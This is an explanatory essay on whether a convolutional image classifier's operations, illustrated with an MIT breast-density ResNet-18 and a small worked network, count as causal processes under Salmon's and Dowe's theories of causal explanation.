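# Causal-mechanical explanation of neural network classification

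## The claim that a classification has a causal explanation

A causal-mechanical explanation accounts for an event by tracing the physical processes and interactions that led to it. The philosopher Wesley Salmon set out this view of explanation in 1984, with things like colliding balls in mind. An image classifier is a computer program that assigns an image to one of several classes. Most classifiers today are artificial neural networks, which are made of many small numerical units in layers. In *What is Interpretability?* (2020), Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argued that the operations by which a network classifies an image are causal processes and interactions in Salmon's sense, so citing them explains the classification.

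Erasmus and colleagues made the argument with medicine in mind. Hospitals have begun to use networks to read scans, and doctors and patients want to know why a network gave the output it did. Many people in machine learning believe that more accurate networks are harder to explain, because high accuracy on a difficult task requires a very complex network. Erasmus and colleagues reply that complexity makes an explanation harder to understand but no less an explanation. This reply holds only if there is an explanation to begin with, and they offer four, one of which is the causal-mechanical description of a network.

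### How an image classifier works

The input to an image classifier is a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel (a colour image needs three per pixel). These numbers pass through layers of nodes. A node takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the products and puts the sum through a simple non-linear function, for instance one that turns negative numbers into zero. The result is the node's signal, or activation, which nodes in the next layer take as input. The last layer produces one score per class, usually a probability, and the program outputs the class with the highest score.

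An automatic procedure sets the network's weights during training. It compares the network's outputs with labels that people have given to thousands of example images, and adjusts the weights a little at a time to bring the outputs closer to the labels. After training, the weights stay fixed, so only the image differs from one classification to the next.

Many image classifiers rely on convolutional layers. In a convolution, a small grid of weights (a filter) slides over the image and takes a weighted sum at each position. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map, which the next layer processes in a similar way.

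### Explanandum and explanans

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, whose 1948 paper opened the modern debate about scientific explanation, called the sentence that describes what needs explaining the explanandum, and the sentences that account for it the explanans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, most theorists accept that statements can be true, accurate and well supported and still explain nothing. For example, a field guide can describe a bird species correctly without giving any reason why the species has its features. Similarly, a complete list of a network's operations is true, but one can still ask whether it explains the network's classification.

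The explanandum, or fact to be explained, is that a network assigned a particular class to a particular image. Suppose a network classifies a mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast) as showing dense tissue. The question of why it gave this output has an answer even when the output is wrong, and it is easy to confuse with two others. One is why the woman's tissue is dense, which is a question for biology, and the other is why the network is usually right about such images, which is a question about its training.

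### Salmon's account and three others

On Salmon's account, when two billiard balls collide, the path of each ball is a causal process, because a scratch on the ball would travel along with it. The collision is a causal interaction, because each ball rolls away with a motion it would not otherwise have had. We explain the collision by tracing the two paths to the point where they meet and describing what happens there. Salmon explains any event in the same way, by tracing all or some of the processes and interactions that led to it and describing those that make it up. This shows where the event fits in the causal structure of the world.

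Erasmus and colleagues apply three other accounts alongside Salmon's:

- **Deductive-nomological.** To explain something is to deduce it from true premises, at least one of which is a law of nature. A steel bearing rolls across a table because magnets attract ferrous metals and someone has brought a magnet close.
- **Inductive-statistical.** To explain something is to show, from a statistical law and the facts of the case, that it was probable. Their example is a patient's breast cancer and her mutated *BRCA1* gene.
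- **New mechanist.** To explain something is to show how organised entities and their activities bring it about, without gaps. Biologists explain the making of a protein by describing how ribosomes, messenger RNA and other molecules bind and move.

### The breast-density system

To illustrate all four accounts, Erasmus and colleagues chose a network that researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital built to rate breast density, the amount of fibroglandular tissue in the breast. Dense tissue raises the risk of cancer and can hide a tumour on the image. Radiologists grade density by eye in four categories, which *Head-to-head comparisons of breast density assessment models using deep learning* lists as almost entirely fatty, scattered areas of density, heterogeneously dense and extremely dense. The grades vary from one radiologist to another, sometimes a good deal, so the network's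 agreement with experts is measured against judgements on which experts themselves differ.

The network is a ResNet-18, a widely used design with 18 layers. The first 17 are convolutional. In the last, every node takes input from the entire previous layer.

Erasmus and colleagues give the data as 58,894 mammograms from 39,272 women, with 41,479 images for training and 8,977 for testing. The paper by the system's developers agrees on the training set and disagrees on the test set. Lehman, Yala, Schuster and colleagues (2019), in *Mammographic Breast Density Assessment Using Deep Learning*, report 41,479 training images from 27,684 women and 8,677 test images from 5,741 women. The figure of "about 8,600" in MIT News' *Automated system identifies dense tissue, a risk factor for breast cancer* also fits 8,677 better, so 8,977 is probably a copying slip in one digit. Nothing in the philosophical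 argument turns on it. (The two sets together leave 8,738 of the 58,894 images over. These were presumably for tuning the network during development.)

The developers measured agreement in three settings. MIT News and Erasmus and colleagues both give the percentages below, and the kappa values come from Lehman and colleagues. Kappa measures agreement and is 1 when two sets of ratings always match and 0 when they match no more often than expected by chance. The developers used a version in which a disagreement of two categories counts twice as heavily as a disagreement of one.

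| Setting | Mammograms | Match over four categories | Match on dense or not dense | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set, against the original radiologist's rating | 8,677 | 77% | 87% | 0.67 |
| Reader study, against the consensus of five radiologists | 500 | – | – | 0.78 |
| Clinic, against the radiologist on duty | 10,763 | 90% | 94% | 0.85 |

The clinical figures look the best but need the most care, because the radiologists saw the network's rating before accepting or rejecting it. The 94% is therefore an acceptance rate (10,149 of 10,763), and a radiologist who is unsure about a borderline breast may well accept the rating already on the screen. The reader-study and test-set rows are better evidence of independent agreement, because the five radiologists in the reader study did not know the network's rating and the test-set ratings came from radiologists' earlier readings. About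 40% of the images in the data fell into the two dense categories, so a program that always answered "not dense" would match the radiologists on roughly 60% of them, compared with the network's 87%.

Disagreement is also hard to interpret. According to Imaging Technology News (2019), Constance Lehman, the study's first author, cautioned that the other 6% of clinical cases are not necessarily errors by the network, since visual assessment of density is subjective.

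### The wording of the claim

The four accounts do not all explain the same thing about this network. The deductive-nomological version explains a single classification by deducing it from the network's architecture, all its weights, the numbers in the input image and the rule that the output is the most probable class. The inductive-statistical version uses the training procedure and the training images as premises to explain the network's accuracy in general, which the table above reports. It does not explain why any one mammogram got its rating. In the new mechanist version, the nodes and layers are the entities, signalling is the activity, and the mechanism starts with the input data and ends with a classification.

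For the causal-mechanical version, Erasmus and colleagues first describe nodes, weights and layers in general terms. They then say that, in the ResNet-18, feeding in the mammogram and "the convolutional operations of each layer are causal processes", and that the causal interactions are the signals that pass from node to node and from layer to layer. They conclude that these processes and interactions lead to the system's output. For one mammogram, the explanation would be that the image enters as a grid of numbers, 17 layers of convolutions work on it in turn, signals pass from each layer to the next, and the last layer produces a score for each density category, with the highest score for, say, "heterogeneously dense".

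That is nearly the whole claim as they state it, and it includes no weights, activations or actual mammogram. They acknowledge this by calling all four of their applications "explanation-sketches", Hempel's term for an outline that still needs its details filled in. Here the details are available, because a computer running the network can store every number it computes. Few of the things scientists try to explain can be recorded so fully. The finished explanation would be an operation trace, the complete list of operations and values by which the network gets from an input to its output.

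On their view, such a trace could be an explanation even if nobody could read it or learn much from it, because an explanation only has to map accurately onto the world in the way the relevant account requires, whether or not anyone finds it satisfying. Prasetya (2022), in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, argued that they had overlooked a fifth account, the unificationist one, on which a good explanation belongs to a small stock of argument patterns that cover many phenomena, and that on this account complexity can make a network less explainable. That dispute does not settle whether the causal-mechanical sketch is right about networks. By their own standard, if convolutions are not causal processes, an accurate trace of them correctly records a computation but is not an explanation of Salmon's kind.

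### Three open questions

The paper itself gives a reason to doubt that its description of a network meets Salmon's definitions. Erasmus and colleagues illustrate Salmon's account with noise-cancelling sound, where two sound waves are the causal processes and their interference is the interaction. In a network, the signals seem to correspond to the waves, and the node that adds them up seems to be where they meet. Yet their description of the network makes the signals the interactions and the operations the processes. This may be only a loose choice of words that swapping the labels would correct. It could also be a sign that the labels do not fit. Deciding between these requires Salmon's exact definitions.

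The description also may not be about anything physical. Unlike a billiard ball, which has a position and a speed, a convolution is arithmetic, and a graphics chip or a person with a pencil can carry it out with the same result. Erasmus and colleagues discuss the hardware only in connection with the new mechanist account, where they propose to treat it as elementary and stay at the level of the network's architecture, at least until some feature of a classification turns out to depend on the circuits. That is a lot to set aside in an account that is entirely about physical causation. *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* makes a related complaint about the field in general, that philosophers explain machine learning with accounts developed mainly for concrete phenomena.

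Even if the description passed on both counts, it might not explain why the image received this class. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a relevant objection by Christopher Hitchcock. A billiard cue leaves chalk on a ball as well as setting it in motion, and the ball carries both along. Only the motion matters to where the balls go after they collide, but the idea of a causal process does not distinguish it from the chalk. Similarly, if a mammogram has a lettered marker in one corner, the marker's pixels go through the same filters as the pixels that show glandular tissue, and both appear in the trace. Erasmus and colleagues grant that James Woodward's account, on which an explanation shows how the outcome would have differed had its causes been different, may handle this problem better. But they regard the gain as one of depth or satisfaction, which in their view has no bearing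 on whether a phenomenon is explainable. A radiologist who asks why a scan was classified as dense usually wants to know which parts of the image the rating depended on, and a trace that includes every pixel does not identify them.

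## From pixels to a class, one operation at a time

Erasmus and colleagues' causal-mechanical description of the breast-density network contains no numbers, so it is hard to tell what counts as one link in the causal chain. A made-up network with two filters and a nine-pixel input image is small enough to work out completely. It uses most of the operations in ResNet-18, and the trace of its operations fits in one table.

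### The formulas

For the convolution of an image I with a filter K, Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference*, write the value at row i and column j of the feature map as

O(i, j) = Σ I(i + u, j + v) × K(u, v)

where the sum runs over every row u and column v of the filter, counting from zero. The filter then moves on by a fixed number of pixels, called the stride. If the stride is 1 and the image has no padding (a border of extra zeros), an image i pixels wide and a filter k pixels wide give a feature map i − k + 1 values wide, according to Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*.

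In signal processing this operation is called cross-correlation, and a true convolution flips the filter first. Dumoulin and Visin note that the two are interchangeable when training sets the weights. The difference matters when checking the example below by hand, because its weights don't come from training and flipping either filter would reverse the sign of every sum.

Most layers take more than one grid of numbers as input. A colour image has three, and a later layer receives one feature map for each filter in the previous layer. A filter then has a separate grid of weights for each input grid. According to the *Conv2d* documentation for PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, the layer computes a filter's output by sliding each weight grid over its own input grid, adding the results position by position, and adding a constant called the bias.

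After a convolution comes the non-linear function, usually the one that turns negative numbers into zero, called the rectified linear unit or ReLU:

ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

Tasou and colleagues explain that a stack of linear layers without a nonlinear function between them would be equivalent to a single linear layer, so depth would add nothing.

Average pooling replaces the n values in a feature map, or in a patch of it, with their mean:

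average = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

The last layer computes a score for each class c from the averages, using weights and a bias that belong to that class:

s(c) = w(c, 1) × x₁ + w(c, 2) × x₂ + … + b(c)

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(c) = exp(s(c)) / Σ exp(s(d))

where the sum runs over all classes d. The class with the highest score always gets the highest probability, so softmax never changes which class wins. It only expresses the gaps between the scores on a different scale.

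### The small network

The small network has one 3×3 image as input and two 2×2 filters, V and H:

```
Image       Filter V     Filter H
0  1  1     -1   1       -1  -1
0  1  1     -1   1        1   1
0  1  1
```

A pixel value of 0 is dark and 1 is bright, so the image shows a vertical edge, with a dark strip on the left. Filter V subtracts the left half of each patch from the right half, which gives a large value where the image gets brighter from left to right. Filter H does the same from top to bottom. The stride is 1, with no padding or bias. Each feature map is therefore 3 − 2 + 1 = 2 values wide and 2 high.

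After ReLU, the network averages each map. If V and H now stand for the two averages, the score for "vertical edge" is 2V − H and the score for "horizontal edge" is 2H − V.

| Step | Operation | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Filter V, top left | (−1×0) + (1×1) + (−1×0) + (1×1) | 2 |
| 2 | Filter V, top right | (−1×1) + (1×1) + (−1×1) + (1×1) | 0 |
| 3 | Filter V, bottom left | (−1×0) + (1×1) + (−1×0) + (1×1) | 2 |
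| 4 | Filter V, bottom right | (−1×1) + (1×1) + (−1×1) + (1×1) | 0 |
| 5 | Filter H, top left | (−1×0) + (−1×1) + (1×0) + (1×1) | 0 |
| 6 | Filter H, top right | (−1×1) + (−1×1) + (1×1) + (1×1) | 0 |
| 7 | Filter H, bottom left | (−1×0) + (−1×1) + (1×0) + (1×1) | 0 |
| 8 | Filter H, bottom right | (−1×1) + (−1×1) + (1×1) + (1×1) | 0 |
| 9 | ReLU on the V map | max(0, 2), max(0, 0), max(0, 2), max(0, 0) | 2, 0, 2, 0 |
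| 10 | ReLU on the H map | max(0, 0), four times | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 11 | Average of the V map | (2 + 0 + 2 + 0) / 4 | 1 |
| 12 | Average of the H map | (0 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 | 0 |
| 13 | Score for "vertical edge" | 2×1 − 1×0 | 2 |
| 14 | Score for "horizontal edge" | 2×0 − 1×1 | −1 |
| 15 | Softmax, "vertical edge" | 7.389 / (7.389 + 0.368) | 0.953 |
| 16 | Softmax, "horizontal edge" | 0.368 / (7.389 + 0.368) | 0.047 |
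| 17 | Choice of the larger probability | 0.953 > 0.047 | "vertical edge" |

This is the whole operation trace for this image. It uses 12 weights (four in each filter and four in the last layer) and 36 multiplications, 32 of them in the convolutions.

ReLU changes nothing here, because no sum is negative. It matters for the mirror image, which has 1, 1, 0 in every row. The V map has 0, 0 in its left column and −2, −2 in its right, and ReLU turns both negative values into zero. Both averages and both scores are then 0, and each class gets a probability of 0.5. So this network can classify a vertical edge only if the bright side is on the right. A third filter with the signs of V reversed would fix that.

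The steps don't all have to happen in the order the table lists them. Steps 1 to 8 can happen in any order or all at once, since none of them uses another's result. Step 9 can happen only after steps 1 to 4. The V and H branches stay separate until steps 13 and 14, which each use both averages.

Many software libraries compute all the positions together. As Tasou and colleagues describe, the software copies each patch of the image into a column of a new grid, writes the filter as a row, and multiplies the two as matrices. For filter V, the row is (−1, 1, −1, 1) and the four columns are (0, 1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 1, 1), (0, 1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 1). The product is (2, 0, 2, 0), as in steps 1 to 4, so the results in the trace are the same under both methods.

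Under Erasmus and colleagues' description, the causal processes in the small network would be steps 1 to 8, and the causal interactions would be the numbers that later steps take from earlier ones. The nodes are also easy to identify. Each position in a feature map is a node, so the convolutional layer has eight. But the nodes don't have their own weights, because the four V nodes all use the same four weights. If each node had a separate weight for each of the nine pixels, the layer would need 72 weights instead of eight.

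With convolutions alone, the chain would stop at step 8, with eight numbers and no class. Erasmus and colleagues' general description of a network covers most of the remaining steps. They write that a node applies a non-linear function to a weighted sum, which describes steps 9, 10, 13 and 14, and they mention output nodes that give probabilities. Averaging is the only step in the small network that they don't describe in some form, but ResNet-18 has more such steps.

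### Scaling up to ResNet-18

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the ResNet family of networks and gives the design of the 18-layer version. That version has 17 convolutional layers, one at the start and two in each of the eight blocks that follow, and ends with a fully connected layer. The standard version takes colour photographs of 224×224 pixels and sorts them into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

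| Stage | Convolutional layers | Filters in each | Filter size | Feature maps afterwards | Parameters (millions) | Multiply-adds (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 1 | 64 | 7×7 | 112×112 | 0.01 | 118 |
| Max pooling | – | – | – | 56×56 | – | – |
| Blocks 1 and 2 | 4 | 64 | 3×3 | 56×56 | 0.15 | 462 |
| Blocks 3 and 4 | 4 | 128 | 3×3 | 28×28 | 0.53 | 411 |
| Blocks 5 and 6 | 4 | 256 | 3×3 | 14×14 | 2.10 | 411 |
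| Blocks 7 and 8 | 4 | 512 | 3×3 | 7×7 | 8.39 | 411 |
| Average pooling | – | – | – | 512 single numbers | – | – |
| Fully connected layer | – | – | – | 1,000 scores | 0.51 | 0.5 |

Parameters are the numbers set during training, mostly weights. A multiply-add multiplies a signal by a weight and adds the product to a running sum. The last two columns come from multiplying the layer sizes, and they add up to the totals in PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet*, 11,689,512 parameters and 1.814 billion operations per image. He and colleagues also give 1.8 billion multiply-adds. *resnet-18-pytorch*, a page from the OpenVINO software toolkit, lists 3.637 billion operations for the same network, about twice as many, presumably because it counts each multiplication and each addition separately.

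Blocks 7 and 8 hold more than 70% of the parameters but do less than a quarter of the multiply-adds. Their filters have many weights but are applied at only 49 positions in each map, whereas the first layer's 9,408 weights are applied at 12,544 positions.

A network that rates breast density has four classes instead of 1,000. If the rest of the design stays the same, its last layer needs 2,052 parameters instead of 513,000, and the total falls to about 11.2 million. The number of operations also depends on image size, because the network applies the same filters at more positions in a larger image.

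To trace one image through the 17 convolutional layers, a table like the one above would need about 2.3 million rows, one for each sum, compared with eight for the small network. This count follows from the feature map sizes, which also appear in Hugging Face's *resnet18.a1_in1k*. The rows would also be longer, because a sum in the last convolutional layer has 4,608 products (nine weights for each of 512 feature maps), compared with four in the small network.

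### What the published description omits

Erasmus and colleagues describe the causal chain without mentioning batch normalisation, skip connections or pooling. All three change the numbers on the way to the output, so a trace without them would give the wrong scores.

Batch normalisation comes straight after each convolution and before ReLU or the skip addition. It rescales every value x in a feature map:

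y = γ × (x − mean) / √(variance + ε) + β

Training sets the parameters γ and β for each map, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Although normalisation layers have these trained parameters, by the usual convention they don't count towards the 18, as *Lecture Notes* (2023), a text on network architectures, points out.

During training, the layer computes the mean and variance from the images the network is processing together. If it still did this in a hospital, one woman's density rating would depend partly on the other scans in her batch, and those scans would belong in the causal explanation of her rating. Ioffe and Szegedy, who introduced the method in *Batch Normalization* (2015), wanted the output to depend only on the input after training, so the finished network uses a fixed mean and variance. In PyTorch, the layer keeps running estimates of both during training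 and uses them afterwards. The trace for one mammogram therefore includes numbers that summarise the training images, but it doesn't include any other patient's scan.

With those values fixed, normalisation only multiplies each signal by one constant and adds another. Suppose the small network had a stored mean of 1 for the V map and 0 for the H map, both variances were 1, γ was 1, β was 0 and ε was small enough to ignore. Normalisation would change the V map from 2, 0, 2, 0 to 1, −1, 1, −1, and ReLU would then change it to 1, 0, 1, 0. The average would be 0.5 and the scores 1 and −0.5, so the probability of "vertical edge" would be 0.818 instead of 0.953.

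Giving filter V a bias of −1 would have the same effect. In general, one can fold a finished normalisation step into the weights and bias of the convolution before it. Erasmus and colleagues mention weights and biases, so they could fairly reply that their description already covers normalisation, provided the trace uses the folded values.

A skip connection is harder to absorb. It carries a block's input x around the block's two convolutions and adds it to their result F(x):

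y = F(x) + x

In PyTorch's code, a block applies convolution, normalisation, ReLU, convolution, normalisation, addition of the block's input, and ReLU, in that order. Suppose that at some position the block's input is 3 and its second normalisation gives −1. The skip connection adds these to get 2, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Without the skip connection, ReLU would receive −1 and output 0.

Three of the eight blocks halve the size of the feature maps and double their number, so the block's input no longer has the same shape as the output it is added to. Kaiming He and colleagues considered either filling the missing maps with zeros or passing the input through a convolution with 1×1 filters. PyTorch's version uses the 1×1 filters, which adds three convolutions to the 17 counted in the network's name. The multiply-adds above include all 20.

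At each of the eight blocks, part of the signal goes through the convolutions and part goes around them on a skip connection. This gives 2⁸ = 256 routes through the blocks, the shortest of which avoids all 16 of the 3×3 convolutions, so it isn't accurate to say that 17 layers work on the image in turn. Filters that only copy signals forward could replace the skip connections, but the resulting network would be wider and have a different trace.

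Skip connections make little difference to accuracy in an 18-layer network. Kaiming He and colleagues trained one without them, and its top-ranked class was wrong for 27.94% of ImageNet validation photographs, compared with 27.88% for ResNet-18. The gap was much larger at 34 layers, with error rates of 28.54% without them and 25.03% with them. An explanation of ResNet-18's output still has to include the skip connections, because the network's weights were learned with them in place.

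The second of the network's two pooling steps, average pooling, comes between the last block and the fully connected layer and replaces each 7×7 feature map with its average. This is a weighted sum in which each of the 49 values is weighted 1/49, so Erasmus and colleagues' description of nodes can be stretched to include it. After this step, the position of a high value within its map no longer matters.

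Max pooling comes after the first convolution, normalisation and ReLU. It slides a 3×3 window over each map and keeps the largest value at each position. Fixed weights can't do this, because the values themselves determine which of the nine is kept. If the small network took the maximum of each map instead of the average, V would be 2, the scores would be 4 and −2, and the probability of "vertical edge" would rise to 0.998. Max pooling is the clearest gap in the published description, because it is neither a convolution nor a function of a weighted sum.

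The trace should start with how the image is prepared for the network. For its pretrained ResNet-18, PyTorch resizes the photograph so that the shorter side is 256 pixels, crops it to the central 224×224 pixels, rescales the values to between 0 and 1, subtracts a fixed mean and divides by a fixed standard deviation. A red value of 0 enters the first layer as about −2.12. The crop removes almost a quarter of a square image, so a lettered marker in the corner of a mammogram might never reach a filter. The breast-density system may prepare its images differently.

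At the other end, PyTorch's model outputs only a list of scores. Softmax and the choice of the highest value (steps 15 to 17 in the small network) happen in whatever program uses the model. Because the explanandum is a class, the chain has to continue at least as far as the comparison that picks the highest score.

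## Causal processes, and whether convolutional layers are such processes

Erasmus and colleagues define a causal process as something that can transfer a mark or its own physical structure continuously through space and time. Their examples are a sound wave moving through air and a particle moving through space. They apply the term to a network's convolutions, which are steps 1 to 8 in the small network. Salmon's definition has more conditions, and he replaced it with a different one in the 1990s, so a convolution can be tested against two definitions.

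### Balls, shadows and marks

Salmon's 1984 theory treats processes as more basic than events. An event takes up little space and time, whereas a process lasts and keeps some of its characteristics throughout. *The Ontology of Causal Process Theories*, by Froeyman, quotes Salmon's example, in which a baseball hitting a window is an event and the ball's flight from the bat to the window is a process.

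By that standard, a moving shadow is a process too, and so is the spot of light that a rotating lamp throws on a wall. But both are pseudo-processes rather than causal processes. According to Phil Dowe's entry *Causal Processes* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a spot of light can cross a large and distant wall faster than light travels. This doesn't violate special relativity, because the speed limit applies only to causal processes.

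Salmon adapted a test from Hans Reichenbach to distinguish causal processes from pseudo-processes. A mark is a local change to a process, and only a causal process can carry one onward by itself. Salmon's favourite example was a spotlight rotating in the middle of a circular building. If someone puts a red filter in the path of a light pulse, the pulse turns red and stays red until it reaches the wall. If someone holds the filter at the wall instead, the moving spot on the wall turns red as it passes the filter and is white again just beyond. Similarly, a scratched ball keeps its scratch as it moves, but a car's shadow that bends as it crosses a signpost regains its shape once past it.

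Salmon (1994), in *Causality without Counterfactuals*, restated the theory as a short list of propositions. Apart from those about interactions, in which processes meet and change each other, they amount to this:

1. A process is anything that shows consistent characteristics.
2. A mark is a change in a characteristic that happens at a single local intersection.
3. A process transmits a mark over an interval if the mark is present at every point of the interval and no further interaction takes place there.
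4. A causal process is a process that can transmit a mark.

The word "can" in the last proposition means that an unscratched ball qualifies as well.

### The at-at account of transmission

The third proposition is Salmon's "at-at" account of transmission. It borrows from a well-known answer to Zeno's paradox of the arrow, on which moving from A to B consists in being at each place in between at the corresponding time. There is no further fact about how the arrow gets from one place to the next. Salmon held the same about marks. A ball transmits a scratch simply by having the scratch at every point along its path.

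Salmon wanted such a minimal account of transmission because of David Hume, who had looked for the connection between a cause and its effect and found nothing he could observe. Salmon thought causal processes were the connection Hume had missed. If transmission required some hidden power, Hume's objection would apply to it too, but we can check whether a mark is present at a series of points.

The mark's presence at every point of the path is not enough, though. Someone could run along the wall holding the red filter in front of the spot, so that the spot stayed red the whole way. The condition about further interactions excludes this case because the runner has to keep marking the spot.

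### Shadows that carry marks

Nancy Cartwright described to Salmon a case that the condition doesn't exclude. Someone fits a red lens to the lamp just before a filter at the wall turns the spot red. The lens then keeps the spot red without further intervention at the wall. To exclude such cases, Salmon required in 1984 that the spot would have stayed white if nobody had marked it at the wall.

That is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened in other circumstances. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1989 that the theory now depended mainly on such statements and could in principle do without the processes. This was a serious problem for Salmon, who wanted causation to be an objective feature of the world and considered counterfactuals too dependent on context.

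Other critics argued that the test excludes too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists sound waves, electric currents and falling bodies as causal processes that can't continue without a medium or a field constantly acting on them. Read strictly, the condition about further interactions disqualifies them, including the sound wave that Erasmus and colleagues use as an example.

The test also counts some shadows as causal processes. In Kitcher's example, a vehicle on skis slides across an ice rink, and a projectile lands on the edge of its shadow and slides along at the same speed. The shadow's outline changes and stays changed. In Dowe's example, the leading edge of the Sydney Opera House's shadow is at first closer to the Harbour Bridge than to the Opera House and later is not. This looks like a lasting change that began at one place. Dowe suggested that only non-relational properties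 should count as marks, which would exclude being closer to one thing than to another, and Salmon agreed.

Pruss's *Processes, Marks and Light-Spots* (2007) came too late to influence Salmon, but its case is the hardest to exclude. An experimenter puts a light-sensitive beetle in a slowly moving spot of light, and the beetle follows the spot along the wall, so the spot has a dark patch wherever it goes. With several beetles, the experimenter could send a message to a colleague at the far end, such as one beetle for dinner and two for going home. This pseudo-process therefore transmits a mark, however the definition is worded.

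One might object that the beetle has to keep interacting with the light. Pruss replies that paint on a deer's back also has to keep sticking to the hair, and nobody would deny that the deer carries the paint along. The best repair he finds allows any interaction with the surroundings that would have happened without the mark. But the lamp would have lit the wall without the beetle, so the spot still passes the test for a causal process.

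By 1994, Salmon had stopped defining causal processes by marks. He came to see a mark as a symptom, useful for finding causal processes as a radioactive tracer is, and sought a different account of what makes them causal. Erasmus and colleagues still define causal processes partly by marks, so Pruss's beetle is a problem for them too.

### Possessing a quantity and transmitting it

Salmon took his replacement criterion from Dowe, who had proposed in 1992 that causal processes involve conserved quantities such as energy, momentum and electric charge. A rolling ball has momentum, while its shadow has a shape, a size and a speed, none of which is a conserved quantity. The criterion uses no counterfactuals, and the beetle is no longer a problem because the spot has no energy of its own, whether or not a beetle is in it.

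Dowe (1995), in *Causality and Conserved Quantities*, defended the view that a process is causal if it possesses a conserved quantity. Salmon (1997), in *Causality and Explanation*, accepted the appeal to conserved quantities but insisted that the process must transmit one. Both define a process by its world line, the path of an object through space and time.

| | Dowe | Salmon |
|---|---|---|
| A causal process is the world line of an object that … | possesses a conserved quantity | transmits a nonzero amount of a conserved quantity throughout its history |
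| This requires that … | science attributes the quantity to the object, in whatever amount | the object keeps a fixed amount from one point to another, with no exchange of that quantity in between |

Their disagreement goes back to the lit wall. The patches of wall that the spot passes over, each counted only while it is lit, together have energy at every moment because the lamp keeps supplying it. Salmon holds that they possess this energy but do not transmit it. In his lecture *Causation*, Salmon (2000) says that transmission requires having the quantity "without replenishment from external sources".

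Dowe answered that a series of lit patches isn't an object. He compared it to a supposed thing that is the coin in his pocket for a while, then the red pen on his desk, then his watch. Salmon replied that the series of patches is continuous, unlike the series of coin, pen and watch. He also objected that Dowe relied on an unexplained notion of what makes something the same object over time. A human body may replace all its cells and still be the same body, so being made of the same material can't be what makes it the same object.

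Salmon's version had its own difficult case, raised by Christopher Hitchcock. A shadow moves across an evenly charged metal plate, and the area in shadow always contains the same amount of charge, with nothing interfering. Salmon answered that the charge belongs to the plate. If the shadow carried charge with it, the charge in each area would rise as the shadow arrived and fall as it left, but it stays constant.

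Dowe didn't adopt the requirement of a fixed amount because a real baseball, which keeps losing momentum to the air, wouldn't meet it. Salmon accepted that, strictly speaking, a gas molecule becomes a different causal process at each collision, and a baseball's flight is a long string of short processes. He thought that in practice people can treat the string as one process when the small exchanges don't matter to them, and he considered this part of the dispute with Dowe mainly a matter of terminology. The disagreement matters more in a network, because almost every step of the trace changes the values.

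Froeyman argues that neither theory gives a new account of what causation is. In his view, the mark theory turns into a counterfactual theory, and the conserved-quantity theory turns into David Fair's 1979 theory that causation is the transfer of energy or momentum.

### One brighter pixel

Erasmus and colleagues don't check a convolution against each of Salmon's conditions. The check that follows is an original one, using the small network.

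The first condition is that a process keeps some of its characteristics. The convolutional layer takes in a grid of nine numbers and produces two grids of four, most of them different from the numbers that went in. This is more like the ball hitting the window than like its flight. A defender could reply that what counts as a single process depends on the scale. Salmon allowed a lot of latitude about this in the Kyoto lecture, where the Earth in its orbit is a single process for most purposes in astrophysics and a complex set of processes in geophysics. So one could treat everything the layer does to an image as a single process. Something would still have to persist through it, and the best candidate is probably information about the image, since Salmon had listed information among the things that causal processes transmit.

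If information about the image persists, a mark on the image should persist too. Suppose someone raises the top middle pixel from 1 to 2, so that the top row becomes 0, 2, 1.

| Stage | Original image | With the brighter pixel |
|---|---|---|
| V map, top row, before ReLU | 2, 0 | 3, −1 |
| H map, top row, before ReLU | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |
| V map, top row, after ReLU | 2, 0 | 3, 0 |
| H map, top row, after ReLU | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
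| Averages of V and H | 1 and 0 | 1.25 and 0 |
| Scores, vertical and horizontal | 2 and −1 | 2.5 and −1.25 |
| Probability of "vertical edge" | 0.953 | 0.977 |

The change does reach the output, which in machine learning is often enough for people to use causal language. For example, Melander and Alaoui (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, break down the contributions of hidden neurons to an image classifier's output into a few recurring patterns. They describe this as revealing causal processes and use the patterns to manipulate the output. In this looser sense, the convolutions in the small network are clearly part of a causal process, but Salmon's conditions require more than an effect on the output.

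The pixel affects four sums, two for each filter, and ReLU erases three of the four changes. ReLU can erase other changes to the image completely. If someone lowers the bottom right pixel of the original image from 1 to 0, one sum in each map falls from 0 to −1, ReLU turns both back into 0, and the probability stays at exactly 0.953. This doesn't rule out convolutional layers as causal processes, because a causal process only has to be able to transmit some mark.

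A more serious problem is that the mark changes. Salmon's 1984 principle requires the modified characteristic itself to be present at every stage, as a scratch on a ball is still a scratch when the ball arrives. Here an extra 1 in a pixel becomes an extra 0.25 in an average and then an extra 0.024 in a probability. Someone who saw only the second run couldn't tell that the brighter pixel had raised the average to 1.25. The average counts as marked only in comparison with the first run, which makes the mark a relational property, like the shadow's distance from the Harbour Bridge. We also learn from the comparison what the average would have been with the original pixel, so the test depends on a counterfactual, as Kitcher's objection would lead us to expect.

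The change also depends on a further operation at every stage, whereas a scratch on a rolling ball stays there without anyone redrawing it. If the computer stopped after the convolution, the 3 and the −1 would stay where they were and no average would change. The V average rises to 1.25 only because ReLU replaces the −1 with 0. Without ReLU, it would be (3 − 1 + 2 + 0) / 4 = 1, the same as for the original image.

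Under Pruss's repair, the convolution, ReLU and averaging wouldn't count as further interactions, because the computer would have carried out the same operations on the original pixel. The layer could then be said to transmit the change. This is probably the best defence of the published description. But the spot with the beetle also passes the repaired test, so passing it no longer shows that something is a causal process rather than a pseudo-process.

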